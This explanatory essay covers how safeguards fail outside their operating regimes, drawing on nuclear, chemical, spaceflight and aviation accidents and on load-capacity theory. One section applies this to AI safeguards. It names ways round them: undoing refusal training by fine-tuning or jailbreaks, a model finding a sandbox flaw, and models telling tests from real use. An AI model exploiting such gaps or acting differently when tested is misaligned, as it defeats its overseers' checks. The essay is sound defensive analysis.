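# Safeguards that protect only within certain operating regimes

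## What an operating regime is and how a safeguard comes to depend on one

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a flood wall, a fuse, a vaccine or a filter that screens an AI system's answers. Each works within some range of conditions, called its operating regime. A household fuse, for instance, stops a fault current at household voltage, but at a much higher voltage the current can jump the gap left by the melted wire. Past the edge of its operating regime, a safeguard protects less or not at all, even if it has no defect.

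Many AI safety measures work only against a model of limited ability, in the kind of product where the developer tested them, or against people who give up after a few hours. The vocabulary for this dependence comes largely from nuclear engineering, whose regulators have argued since the 1950s over how severe an accident a plant should be designed to withstand.

### A wall six metres high

Suppose a river town has a flood wall 6 metres high. When the water is at 5.9 metres, the streets stay dry. If it rises another 60 centimetres, to 6.5 metres, the river pours over the whole length of the wall and floods the town about as badly as if there were no wall.

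Suppose the engineers reviewed the flood records, chose 5.5 metres as the worst flood to prepare for, and added half a metre for waves and error. The 5.5-metre flood is the wall's design basis, the worst conditions they deliberately built it to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary defines the term as the range of conditions and events that designers take explicitly into account. A design basis is therefore a decision people made based on the records they had, and the next flood may be larger.

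Margin is the distance between the expected conditions and the conditions at which the safeguard fails. If an ordinary spring brings 4 metres of water, the town has 2 metres of margin in an ordinary spring and half a metre in the design-basis flood. (Engineers have formulas for cases where both heights are uncertain.) Margin can shrink even if the wall stays the same, because silt raises the river bed or a town upstream builds its own wall and sends more water downstream.

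The stretch from 5.9 to 6.5 metres is a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions brings a large loss of protection. Other safeguards lose protection gradually. Suppose the town had no wall and each household had put its house on stilts, with floor heights spread evenly from 5 to 7 metres. A flood of 5.5 metres would then wet a quarter of the houses, 6 metres half of them and 6.5 metres three quarters. The stilts would do worse than the wall in any flood between 5 and 6 metres. But people could tell from the first wet floors how exposed the town was, and a forecast 20 centimetres too low would mean that one more house in ten flooded. A town that knows its river well should probably prefer the wall, but one with only a few decades of records has reason to consider stilts as well.

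Nuclear designers deal with cliff-edge effects mainly by leaving a safety margin. The IAEA's design requirements for nuclear power plants, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1)*, call for enough margin to avoid these effects, according to slides from a 2024 IAEA training course on the requirements. Designers must show that the equipment serving as the last defence against a large or early release of radioactive material has margin even against hazards more severe than the design basis.

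They also use defence in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that one can fail without harm following. The IAEA distinguishes five levels for a reactor, from preventing abnormal operation to limiting damage after a release, and treats the independence of the levels as essential. Safeguards can easily lose that independence. Drainage pumps behind the flood wall are not an independent second layer if their motors stand at street level, because water that comes over the wall floods the motors too. The 2011 tsunami similarly overran both the sea defences and the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

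### Passive and active safeguards

The wall needs no electricity and no one to switch it on, so it is a passive safeguard, one that works by its structure or by natural forces. A pump is an active one. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) gives a working test. A component needs a signal to start, a force to move it from its normal state to its protective one, and some means of carrying on afterwards. It is passive if it supplies all three itself and active if any has to come from outside.

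In practice, passivity comes in degrees. The flood wall belongs in the agency's highest category, which covers things with no moving parts and no moving fluid, such as hardened buildings. The lowest category includes systems that need an outside signal to start but then run on gravity, batteries or compressed gas. The drafters also considered defining "passive" as "no moving parts", but had trouble with check valves (one-way valves that the flow itself opens), which some of them did not think reliable enough to count as passive. They decided that the word should describe how a thing works and treated reliability as a separate question.

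Readers of sales literature can miss that separation. "Passive" means independent of power and of people, but a passive safeguard may depend on conditions as much as any other. The wall needs no power, but its protection is still limited by its height of 6 metres. The IAEA warned that passivity should not be equated with reliability, "even less with assured adequacy of the safety feature". It also considered "fail-safe" meaningful only for a stated kind of failure. For example, control rods that drop into a reactor when the power goes off are fail-safe against a power cut but not against a bent guide tube.

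Some passive systems have narrower operating regimes than the active ones they replace. In a cooling loop that runs by natural circulation, for example, hot water rises and cooled water sinks, so no pump is needed, but the driving force is weak. WENRA's *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), a review by western European nuclear regulators, describes the consequences. Gas that does not condense can collect in the pipes and block the flow. The pressure may be too low to open a check valve that a pump would reliably push open. If the loop releases its heat to the outside air, the weather can affect how well it works. The loop also changes its own conditions as it runs, because cooling the reactor reduces the temperature difference that drives the water. WENRA concluded that showing a sufficient distance from a cliff edge may be harder than usual for such systems.

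A loop of this kind can stall with every pipe and valve intact because conditions have left the range in which its physics works. Engineers call this functional failure. Software, which relies on logic rather than physics, can fail in the same way. A spam filter trained on last year's spam misses this year's, even though its code runs as written.

### How regulators came to choose a worst accident

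The history of the design basis explains some of its weaknesses. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission judged its first commercial reactors case by case, because designs varied and almost nobody had run one. In 1956 the chairman of its safety advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

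Regulators had to decide which accidents a reactor's design must withstand. The *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes the dilemma this posed for the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. If designers had to assume the worst conceivable accident, no site near a city would be acceptable. A 1957 study for the commission had estimated 3,400 early deaths and 43,000 injuries if half of the core's radioactive fission products reached the open air. If designers could instead claim protection against every possible accident, any site would be acceptable, but the list of accidents had to be complete and the equipment could never fail. In a draft siting rule of May 1959, the commission took a middle course and introduced the "maximum credible accident". The final rule of 1962 dropped the phrase but kept the idea, which became the set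 of design basis accidents that a plant must withstand.

For the common type of US reactor, the most demanding accident considered in the design is usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, with water rushing from both ends. Analysts add a loss of outside power and one further failure, typically a backup diesel generator that does not start. Engineers then know how much pressure the containment building must hold and how much heat they must remove. The analysis leaves out accidents that regulators do not consider credible. Until 1966, according to the NRC, regulators treated the containment as an independent barrier that would stay intact even if the core melted. They knew that the core and the containment could fail together, for example if the steel vessel around the core burst, but they set that case aside.

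### Safeguards on AI systems

AI developers have a comparable set of measures, with much less operating experience behind them.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. The model keeps the ability to fulfil those requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that a little further training, sometimes on only dozens of harmful examples, can undo refusal training. It also acknowledges that a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, can bypass refusal training.

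A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model, but it catches only content similar enough to what it was trained to catch.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach, for example to a single folder with no internet access. Of all these measures, it is the most like the flood wall, because it does not rely on the model's good behaviour. But it protects only if it has no gap that the model can find.

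Monitoring uses software, and sometimes people, to watch how a model behaves and what its users ask for, and to step in when something looks wrong. Much of it happens after the event, so it protects only if someone reacts before the harm is done.

Access limits control who may use a model and which of its abilities they get. Developers check identities, reserve some functions for vetted users, and release models in stages. These limits no longer protect once someone they were meant to exclude has an account or a copy of the model.

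Refusal training is the closest to being passive in the nuclear sense, because it is built into the model and works without anyone's attention. Monitoring is at the other extreme, because it needs staff and servers. As with the wall, we can't infer from this how wide a range of conditions either can handle. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a measure's effectiveness may vary with the model and how the developer makes it available, and that developers choose among measures based partly on what attackers can do. Most of the dependence is on the three conditions below.

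| Condition | Within the operating regime | Past the edge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capability | A sandbox holds a model that cannot find flaws in the sandbox's software | A later model finds one |
| The deployment setting | A classifier screens every answer on the developer's own service | Someone downloads the model and runs it without the classifier |
| The attacker's skill and budget | Refusal training stops a curious user who asks once | A paid team works for weeks until it has a jailbreak |

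These conditions change for different reasons. Developers raise capability with each new model. The setting changes whenever a customer puts a model into a new harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and limits. Attackers change because they learn, so the comparison with floods does not hold for them. An adaptive attacker, one who studies a particular safeguard and adjusts to it, attacks wherever the protection is weakest. A long quiet period is therefore weaker evidence about an AI safeguard than fifty years of water levels are about a flood wall.

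### Edges that announce themselves, and edges crossed unnoticed

Everyone in a town notices when the river comes over the flood wall. But if a 6-metre wall sinks 40 centimetres into soft ground during ten dry years, it protects only against water up to 5.6 metres, and nobody will find out until the next big flood unless somebody measures it. The IAEA calls this kind of undetected degradation a latent weakness.

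An AI safeguard can leave its operating regime with or without warning. If a classifier's server crashes, alarms go off, but if the classifier lets a dangerous answer through, it may leave the same record as it would for a harmless one. Rising model capability is even harder to notice, because developers learn of it mainly through tests, which also work only within a certain operating regime. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Leaving the regime unnoticed is worst when protection drops suddenly, because a gradual decline at least produces small losses that someone might notice.

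### Kinds of evidence

Accident investigations give the fullest account of how protection fails under real conditions, often down to the minute. But they cover only accidents that happened, and the best of them concern older technologies, so for AI they are useful as a source of mechanisms to look for. Theory can predict where a safeguard will stop working before anyone reaches that point, provided the theory's assumptions hold. For questions about models that do not exist yet, there may be little to go on except arguments from current models.

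Controlled experiments vary one condition and keep the rest fixed, which makes them the best evidence that a safeguard depends on that condition, but their results apply to the set-up that produced them. Researchers in Idaho, for example, got different but sound results when they tested emergency reactor cooling with different piping. In 1971, as the NRC recounts, they used a small model reactor with a single loop of pipe. When they broke the loop, the escaping steam kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and regulators brought in stricter rules. By 1973 the researchers had added a second, unbroken loop, as real reactors have, and the water cooled the simulated core in every test.

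In an adversarial test, people attack a safeguard on purpose. A successful attack proves that an attacker with that much skill and time can get through, but a failed one shows only that this team did not manage it in the time it had. Incidents in real use are not artificial like tests, but the record omits those that nobody noticed.

Developers' own rules are evidence of what the developers assume. Many require stronger safeguards once a system reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Some developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Such rules affect what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Other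 kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether the added safeguards work. Finally, trials of remedies test whether people or software can notice the edge of a regime in time and fall back on something safer. A developer may know roughly where an edge lies and still be unable to do that.

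## Accident investigations: barriers and automatic protections outside their design conditions

Official accident investigators can spend years on a single event, raising wreckage from the sea floor, reading control-room logs and rebuilding the failed part in a laboratory. The five accidents below involve a pressure vent, a rocket seal, a reactor's shutdown rods, a cooling loop and an airliner's stall warning. In each, the safeguard met its specification or followed its designers' logic, but it failed to protect because conditions were outside the range the designers had prepared for.

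### A vent too small for a runaway reaction

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive called MCMT in a single steel reactor. The process gave off heat and hydrogen gas. Water in a jacket around the reactor carried the heat away. If the pressure rose too far, a rupture disk (a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure) would let the gas out before the vessel gave way. Such a disk is passive and rarely fails to open. But gas can leave only as fast as the vent allows, so a designer has to decide the highest rate of gas production it must handle. T2's vent could handle normal production but, according to H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, was too small for a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction makes more heat.

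T2 designed the process around a 1-litre reactor and went straight to one of 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres), according to ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023). A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume, but a cooling jacket removes heat only through the reactor wall. If the two vessels had the same shape, the large one had about a twentieth as much wall area per litre. After 41 batches, T2 increased the load by a third, and operators began to see unexpected rises in temperature.

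The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, later tested the recipe and found two heat-producing reactions, the intended one and another that began above 390°F (199°C). Chemists usually stay about 100°C below the temperature at which a known dangerous reaction starts, according to *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, from ACS GCIPR, an industry group for greener chemistry. T2 regularly ran at up to about 190°C, which left a margin of roughly 10°C.

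On 19 December 2007, operators at T2 Laboratories reported a cooling problem during the 175th batch. Either the water pipe was blocked or a valve had failed, and the cooling system had no backup. About ten minutes later the reactor burst. The rupture disk had opened as it should, but only about ten seconds before the explosion, according to ioMosaic. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers says the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT. It killed one of the two owners and three employees. The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. runaway reaction* (2009) lists 32 people injured.

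Nobody at T2 had tested how the mixture behaved when it overheated, so the vent's design basis left out the worst case. T2 had several near misses in earlier batches, but the CSB concluded that the company still did not recognise the hazard. The near misses may even have been reassuring, because the cooling caught up each time, but they did not test the vent.

Seventeen years later, on 12 November 2024, a runaway reaction burst another 2,500-gallon reactor, killing two workers at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The pressure had exceeded the capacity of the emergency relief system, according to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion*.

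### Rubber seals in the cold

Nobody had identified the limit at T2, but before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers had identified a limit and argued for it.

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of four steel segments filled with solid fuel. Where two segments met, a pair of rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, kept the burning gas inside. The gas did most of the sealing by getting behind the ring and pushing it into the gap. This had to happen quickly because the joint spread open as pressure built. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) calculated that the gap at the first ring widened by up to 0.74 millimetres in the first 600 milliseconds. Ideally, the ring would seal within 100 to 200 milliseconds.

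In the commission's tests, a compressed rubber O-ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times more responsive in springing back than one at 30°F (−1°C). When Challenger launched on the morning of 28 January 1986, the air at the pad was at 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The coldest part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C). Smoke came out of the joint less than a second after ignition. A flame appeared at 58 seconds and reached the external fuel tank, and at about 73 seconds the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew.

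The temperature needed for the O-ring to seal depended on the initial gap between the metal parts. The commission's engineers tested small joints, varying both the temperature and the gap. With a gap of 0.5 millimetres, the ring usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.1 millimetres, about what Challenger's joint had, it did not seal at 25°F, was marginal at 40 to 50°F and sealed consistently without any leak only at 55°F. The tighter joint was more dangerous because it squeezed the ring against every wall of its groove, leaving no space for the gas to get behind it. Earlier flights had slightly enlarged the reused segments, which changed the fit.

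NASA's minimum temperature for the boosters applied only to the fuel. The commission put the average fuel temperature on launch day at 57°F, 17 degrees above the minimum. A large mass of fuel changes temperature slowly, but the joints had cooled overnight. Each joint's second O-ring was not an independent backup, because it was as cold as the first. Tests also showed that rainwater freezing in the joint could push the second O-ring out of place.

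Before the Challenger accident, all three shuttle launches in air colder than 61°F had left heat damage or soot around the O-rings, compared with four of the 21 launches in warmer air. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven damaged ones was about 2 percent. Anyone who looked only at the damaged flights could easily have missed the pattern, because the joint temperatures on those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F.

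Besides temperature, the pressure used in leak tests was a suspected cause of the O-ring problems. Technicians checked each joint by pumping gas between its two rings, and over the years they had raised the test pressure fourfold. O-ring problems rose from 14 percent of flights at the lowest test pressure to 56 percent at the highest, probably because the gas blew holes in the protective putty. The flight record alone was not enough to separate the effects of temperature and pressure, but laboratory tests showed that cold by itself could stop a ring from sealing.

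Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised in writing against launching below 53°F. They took that figure from the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight, not from a calculated limit. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice, though the engineers kept objecting. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who decided to launch knew of neither the advice nor the objections, and it thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. It also found that, in the years before the launch, managers at NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the flaw in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

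### A reactor whose feedback changed sign

At Chernobyl, the people who knew about the danger were even further from the people at the controls. Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor with a graphite core and about 1,660 channels in which water flowed past the fuel. A reactor is easier to run if it has a negative power coefficient, which means that the overall effect of a small rise in power is to bring the power down again. With a positive coefficient, a rise in power causes a further rise.

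In an RBMK reactor, hotter fuel slowed the chain reaction, while steam sped it up, because steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water and the graphite kept the reaction going either way. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's safety advisers, concluded that the two effects together slowed the reaction in normal operation but sped it up at the time of the accident.

Steam's effect on reactivity was slightly negative with fresh fuel. It became strongly positive as the fuel aged and operators removed the fixed neutron absorbers that had been loaded with it, and withdrawing control rods made it more positive still. Low power and a high flow of water also meant that the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of new steam at the bottom.

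A Soviet state commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, found that nobody had measured or calculated the RBMK's steam effect below 50 percent of full power. The designers had also set no lower limit on power. Even above 50 percent, some measurements with aged fuel gave a slightly positive power coefficient. Calling the RBMK stable at high power and unstable at low power therefore slightly oversimplifies its behavior, though the description fits the night of the accident well enough.

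The operators still had the emergency shutdown system, which drives neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorber. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which increased the effect of inserting the rod. But when a rod was fully up, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out and sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

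How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly in the core, which operators called the reactivity margin and counted in equivalent rods. After the accident, Soviet researchers calculated what the shutdown system would do at different margins.

| Reactivity margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slows the reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | Slows it only weakly in the first six seconds |
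| 7 rods | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

Just before the accident, the margin was 8 rods, according to a calculation made afterwards at another plant. The crew probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

The crew was testing whether a turbine, while slowing to a stop, could still power the cooling pumps in a blackout. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power, but the power dropped to about 30 megawatts while they were switching between control systems. They withdrew control rods to raise it to 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test.

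The test at Chernobyl began at 1:23:04 a.m. on 26 April 1986 and ran without incident for 36 seconds. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the Soviet commission could not establish. Three seconds later, the power had passed 530 megawatts. Nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, instruments indicated that fuel channels had ruptured. The control rods jammed about halfway down.

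Physicists had measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl Unit 4 and a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The institute in charge of the science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the limit was never imposed. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. Operators thought the minimum margin was there to keep the power evenly spread through the core. One of them wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documents never mentioned that the shutdown system would do the opposite of its job at a low margin.

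Following the operating rules might not have prevented an accident like Chernobyl. The Soviet commission described an RBMK running at full power with a permitted reactivity margin of 26 rods. If an automatic system cut the power to 200 to 300 megawatts, the margin could be below 15 rods about an hour later, and any attempt to shut the reactor down could then repeat the accident.

### A cooling loop that needed control power

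The isolation condenser in Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a safeguard meant to cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes that ran through a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back down by gravity. The tank held enough water for about eight hours of cooling, according to the American Nuclear Society. A valve in the return line had to open to start the loop.

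The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. The shaking was nearly equal to what the plant's designers had assumed, but the tsunami, which began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake, was much higher than they had planned for. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had based its protection on a wave of about 5.7 metres. TEPCO estimates that the actual wave was about 13 metres high and that it left water 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around Units 1 to 4. The ground there is 10 metres above sea level, so the water reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres above sea level. Many accounts give the wave's height as 14 metres.

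The flood knocked out the diesel generators and the batteries that supplied direct current to the instruments and controls. The condenser could move water without this current, but its valves needed it to stay open. Designers had set up the circuit that detects broken pipes to close the isolation valves when it loses power, just as it does when it detects a break. Closing the valves keeps radioactive steam inside if a pipe has broken, but it cuts off the cooling if a flood caused the power loss.

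The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. The valves are motor-driven, so the signal to close must have come while some power remained. That may be why they did not close all the way. The book chapter *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes the design as "fail-dangerous" in this situation.

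In a 2008 trial calculation, TEPCO's own engineers had estimated waves of up to 15.7 metres at the site, but the company treated the result as hypothetical and asked outside experts to review the method. INPO (2012), a safety body run by the US nuclear industry, concluded that neither TEPCO nor the wider industry was prepared to maintain critical safety functions in such extreme conditions.

Units 5 and 6 at the same plant stand on ground a few metres higher, so the water around them was less than 1.5 metres deep. One of Unit 6's diesel generators kept working, and operators used it to bring both reactors under control.

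TEPCO holds that the tsunami alone caused the accident at Unit 1. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament could not rule out that the earthquake had already caused a small coolant leak, partly because workers had seen water leaking in the condenser room. If it did, a barrier failed in shaking close to its design basis.

### A stall warning that fell silent

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. In normal operation, an A330's computers prevent the pilots from stalling it by limiting the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In a stall, that angle is so large that the air no longer follows the wing and much of the lift disappears.

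The computers that limit the angle of attack need airspeed readings from pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. If the readings disagree, the autopilot disconnects and the angle-of-attack protection switches off. This is reasonable because a computer acting on a false airspeed could cause a crash. But the pilots must then take control just when their own instruments are unreliable, and extra probes do not help much if ice blocks all of them at once.

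Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 as it flew through cloud over the Atlantic. The airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The instruments disagreed for a little under a minute, according to an update from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, republished by ATC Network as *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. The pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up during that minute and after it, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

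A separate stall warning still worked, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which recounts the BEA's findings. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The aircraft's systems reject angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms on the runway, where an airliner moving that slowly normally is. Air France 447 was falling with its nose high, and so little air was entering the probes that the measured speed dropped below the limit.

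The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst. If the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again because the measured speed would rise back above 60 knots. Pulling back again could then silence it.

The crew never mentioned the stall. They either thought the warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack. The BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds, Flying magazine reported.

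Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had shortcomings, according to AVweb, and the airline had started replacing them on 30 May, two days before the crash. The European safety regulator had studied earlier cases of icing and confirmed that the failure was serious, but had decided not to require replacement.

### Four ways across an edge

The investigators' findings suggest four ways a safeguard ends up outside its operating regime. The table gives the main one for each accident.

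| Accident | What the safeguard could handle | What it met | How it crossed the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 Laboratories | Gas from normal production | A runaway reaction | Nobody had considered the condition |
| Challenger | Joints at 53°F or warmer on earlier flights | A joint at about 28°F | Managers ignored a known limit |
| Chernobyl Unit 4 | Shutdown with plenty of rods partly inserted | A margin of 8 rods | The shutdown system had a hidden dependence |
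| Fukushima Unit 1 | Loss of pumping power | Loss of control power as well | The valves had a hidden dependence |
| Air France 447 | Valid airspeed readings | Iced probes, then a measured speed below 60 knots | A sensor left its valid range |

Most of the cases fit more than one row. At Fukushima the sea defences failed after TEPCO had set aside a calculation of a much higher wave, so that case is closer to ignoring a limit. A dependence can also be hidden from some people and known to others. Chernobyl's operators did not know what their shutdown rods could do, but the designers had known for more than two years.

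The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More testing would probably have saved the people at T2, where nobody had heated the mixture to see what happened. It would have done less for Challenger, whose engineers already had enough evidence to object but no power to stop the launch. To find a hidden dependence, someone has to trace everything a safeguard needs, including whatever keeps its valves open. And a warning system needs a rule for bad data. Silence can mean either that all is well or that the sensor has stopped making sense, and on Air France 447 the two sounded the same. (Ariane 501, a rocket lost in 1996, also had software that received a value outside its range.)

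AI safeguards can have similar flaws. A monitor that skips any output it cannot read has the same weakness as the stall warning. A classifier that works only while another service passes it every answer is dependent in much the same way as the condenser's valves.

Every accident except Fukushima followed similar events that ended without disaster or with much less harm: hot batches at T2, sooty O-rings, an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975, and earlier icing of pitot probes. In each case, the people in charge could take the outcome as proof that the safeguard had a safety margin.

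### Finding out on purpose: EBR-II

On 3 April 1986, three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho deliberately tested a reactor under the kind of conditions its automatic shutdown was meant to prevent. The Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II) was a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. The team ran it at full power, disabled the automatic shutdown and cut the electricity to the pumps that drove sodium through the core.

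As the core heated up, its materials expanded, so more neutrons escaped between the atoms of fuel and the chain reaction died down. The core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell. In a second test, also from full power, the team stopped the secondary coolant pump so that the heat could not be carried away. The reactor again shut itself down. *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests* reports that the temperature changes were mild and nothing was damaged.

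The team had worked up to the full-power tests in steps. In May 1985 they ran similar tests from reduced power, keeping the temperature well below the point at which the fuel and its metal casing start to melt together. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reports that the results agreed well with predictions from two computer models. For the full-power tests, the team also installed special systems that could stop the reactor at any time, but never needed them, according to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor. They were confident enough to invite about 60 visitors.

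Chernobyl's crew was also running a safety test that month, with some automatic protections switched off. But they changed the plan on the spot and started the test at less than a third of the planned power, with the reactor in a state nobody had analysed. The reactor's physics also differed, and that mattered more than how the crew ran the test. Careful preparation would not have made an RBMK's feedback negative, though it might have shown the crew that they should not start.

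EBR-II's success was demonstrated only under certain conditions. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* attributes it mainly to the reactor's metal fuel, and most power reactors use ceramic fuel. The tests covered a loss of coolant flow and a loss of cooling, but not accidents that begin with a surge in power, which the team was still working on. EBR-II was also small, so researchers proposed repeating the tests in a 400-megawatt reactor next. Still, the tests are better evidence of EBR-II's safety than years of uneventful running could be, because the team predicted what would happen and then created conditions in which the prediction could fail.

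### What accident reports cannot tell us

When a safeguard works outside its design conditions, there is usually no inquiry and often no record. We therefore cannot use accident reports to estimate how often warnings like those before Challenger are followed by no accident. Four shuttle launches in warm weather also had seal damage, and all four crews returned safely.

Hindsight can also seriously distort an investigation, as Chernobyl shows. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers relied on what Soviet experts told them and put most of the blame on the operators. They wrote, for example, that the rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts. In their 1992 revision, they acknowledged that no such rule had existed, withdrew several other alleged violations, and put much more weight on the reactor's design, though they still judged some of the operators' actions harshly.

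Even the revised account leaves the start of the power surge uncertain. Soviet researchers simulated it and found that, with a 20 percent change in the assumed starting distribution of power, the reactor's power could be either 31 or 64 times its starting level about six and a half seconds after the shutdown began. Between 5 and 40 fuel assemblies could reach the point of destruction. Because the results are so sensitive to this assumption, the reconstruction can show that the shutdown rods were able to destroy the reactor, but not that they did so without some other disturbance.

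The findings on Challenger and T2 are firmer because investigators reproduced the key step in each accident. They chilled O-rings and found that they failed to seal, and they ran T2's recipe and found the second reaction. These tests are good evidence of how a safeguard fails, independent of the accidents themselves.

No case report gives a failure rate. T2 made 174 batches before the one that exploded, but we can't apply a rate of 1 in 175 to other plants, or even to T2 itself, because the company changed the recipe along the way. To estimate how often a safeguard fails near its limits, we would need a record of every time it came close to them, including the times it held. Such a record existed for the shuttle's seals before the accident, but it covered 24 flights, only three of them in the cold.

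## Theory: calculating where a safeguard stops protecting

When a safeguard has rarely come near its limits, engineers can try to calculate where it will fail. The result may be a probability of failure for a cooling loop, the amount an image can change without changing a classifier's answer, or a proof about software that holds as long as certain assumptions do. Most of the serious errors come from the inputs and assumptions that people supply.

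### Load and capacity

A safeguard's load is the demand on it, and its capacity is the most load it can withstand. The safeguard fails when load exceeds capacity. The flood wall's capacity was exactly 6 metres, but in practice both load and capacity are usually uncertain.

Suppose capacity has a mean of C and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of s, while load has a mean of L and a standard deviation of t. If the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, then capacity minus load is also normal, with mean C − L and standard deviation √(s² + t²). The safeguard fails when this difference is negative, so

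P(failure) = Φ(−(C − L)/√(s² + t²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below x.

Let C = 10 and s = t = 1. If L = 6, capacity exceeds load by 4 on average, which is 2.8 standard deviations of the difference, so P is about 0.002. The table shows the effect of raising the load, both with this spread and with a quarter of it.

| Mean load L | P(failure), s = t = 1 | P(failure), s = t = 0.25 |
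|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.000000008 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| 12 | 0.92 | practically 1 |

With the wider spread, the safeguard is more than thirty times as likely to fail at a mean load of 8 as at 6. At 8 it still holds 92 times in 100, so a short run of trials would often show no failures at either load. With the narrower spread, the chance of failure rises sharply between mean loads of 9 and 11.

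A gradual column can describe either gradual or sudden failure. If the spread comes from real variation in capacity, as with houses on stilts of different heights, some of the protection fails early and gives a warning. If the capacity is fixed but we don't know its value, the protection still fails suddenly, at a point we don't know.

The small probabilities also depend heavily on the assumption that the distributions are bell curves. If we knew only the means and standard deviations, we could say only that P is at most 11 percent for L = 6 (by Cantelli's inequality). Assuming bell curves brings this down to 0.2 percent.

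The result also depends on whether load and capacity are independent. A heatwave, for example, raises the demand on a power transformer and makes it harder to cool, so load rises as capacity falls. If the correlation between them is −0.5, P at L = 6 rises from 0.2 to 1 percent.

### Cooling loops driven by warm water

Reactor engineers use this model for functional failures of natural-circulation cooling. The IAEA's *Progress in Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Reliability* (2014) takes the idea from fracture mechanics, in which the load is the stress on a part and the capacity is its strength. For a cooling loop, the load could be the water flow needed to remove the heat, and the capacity could be the flow the loop achieves.

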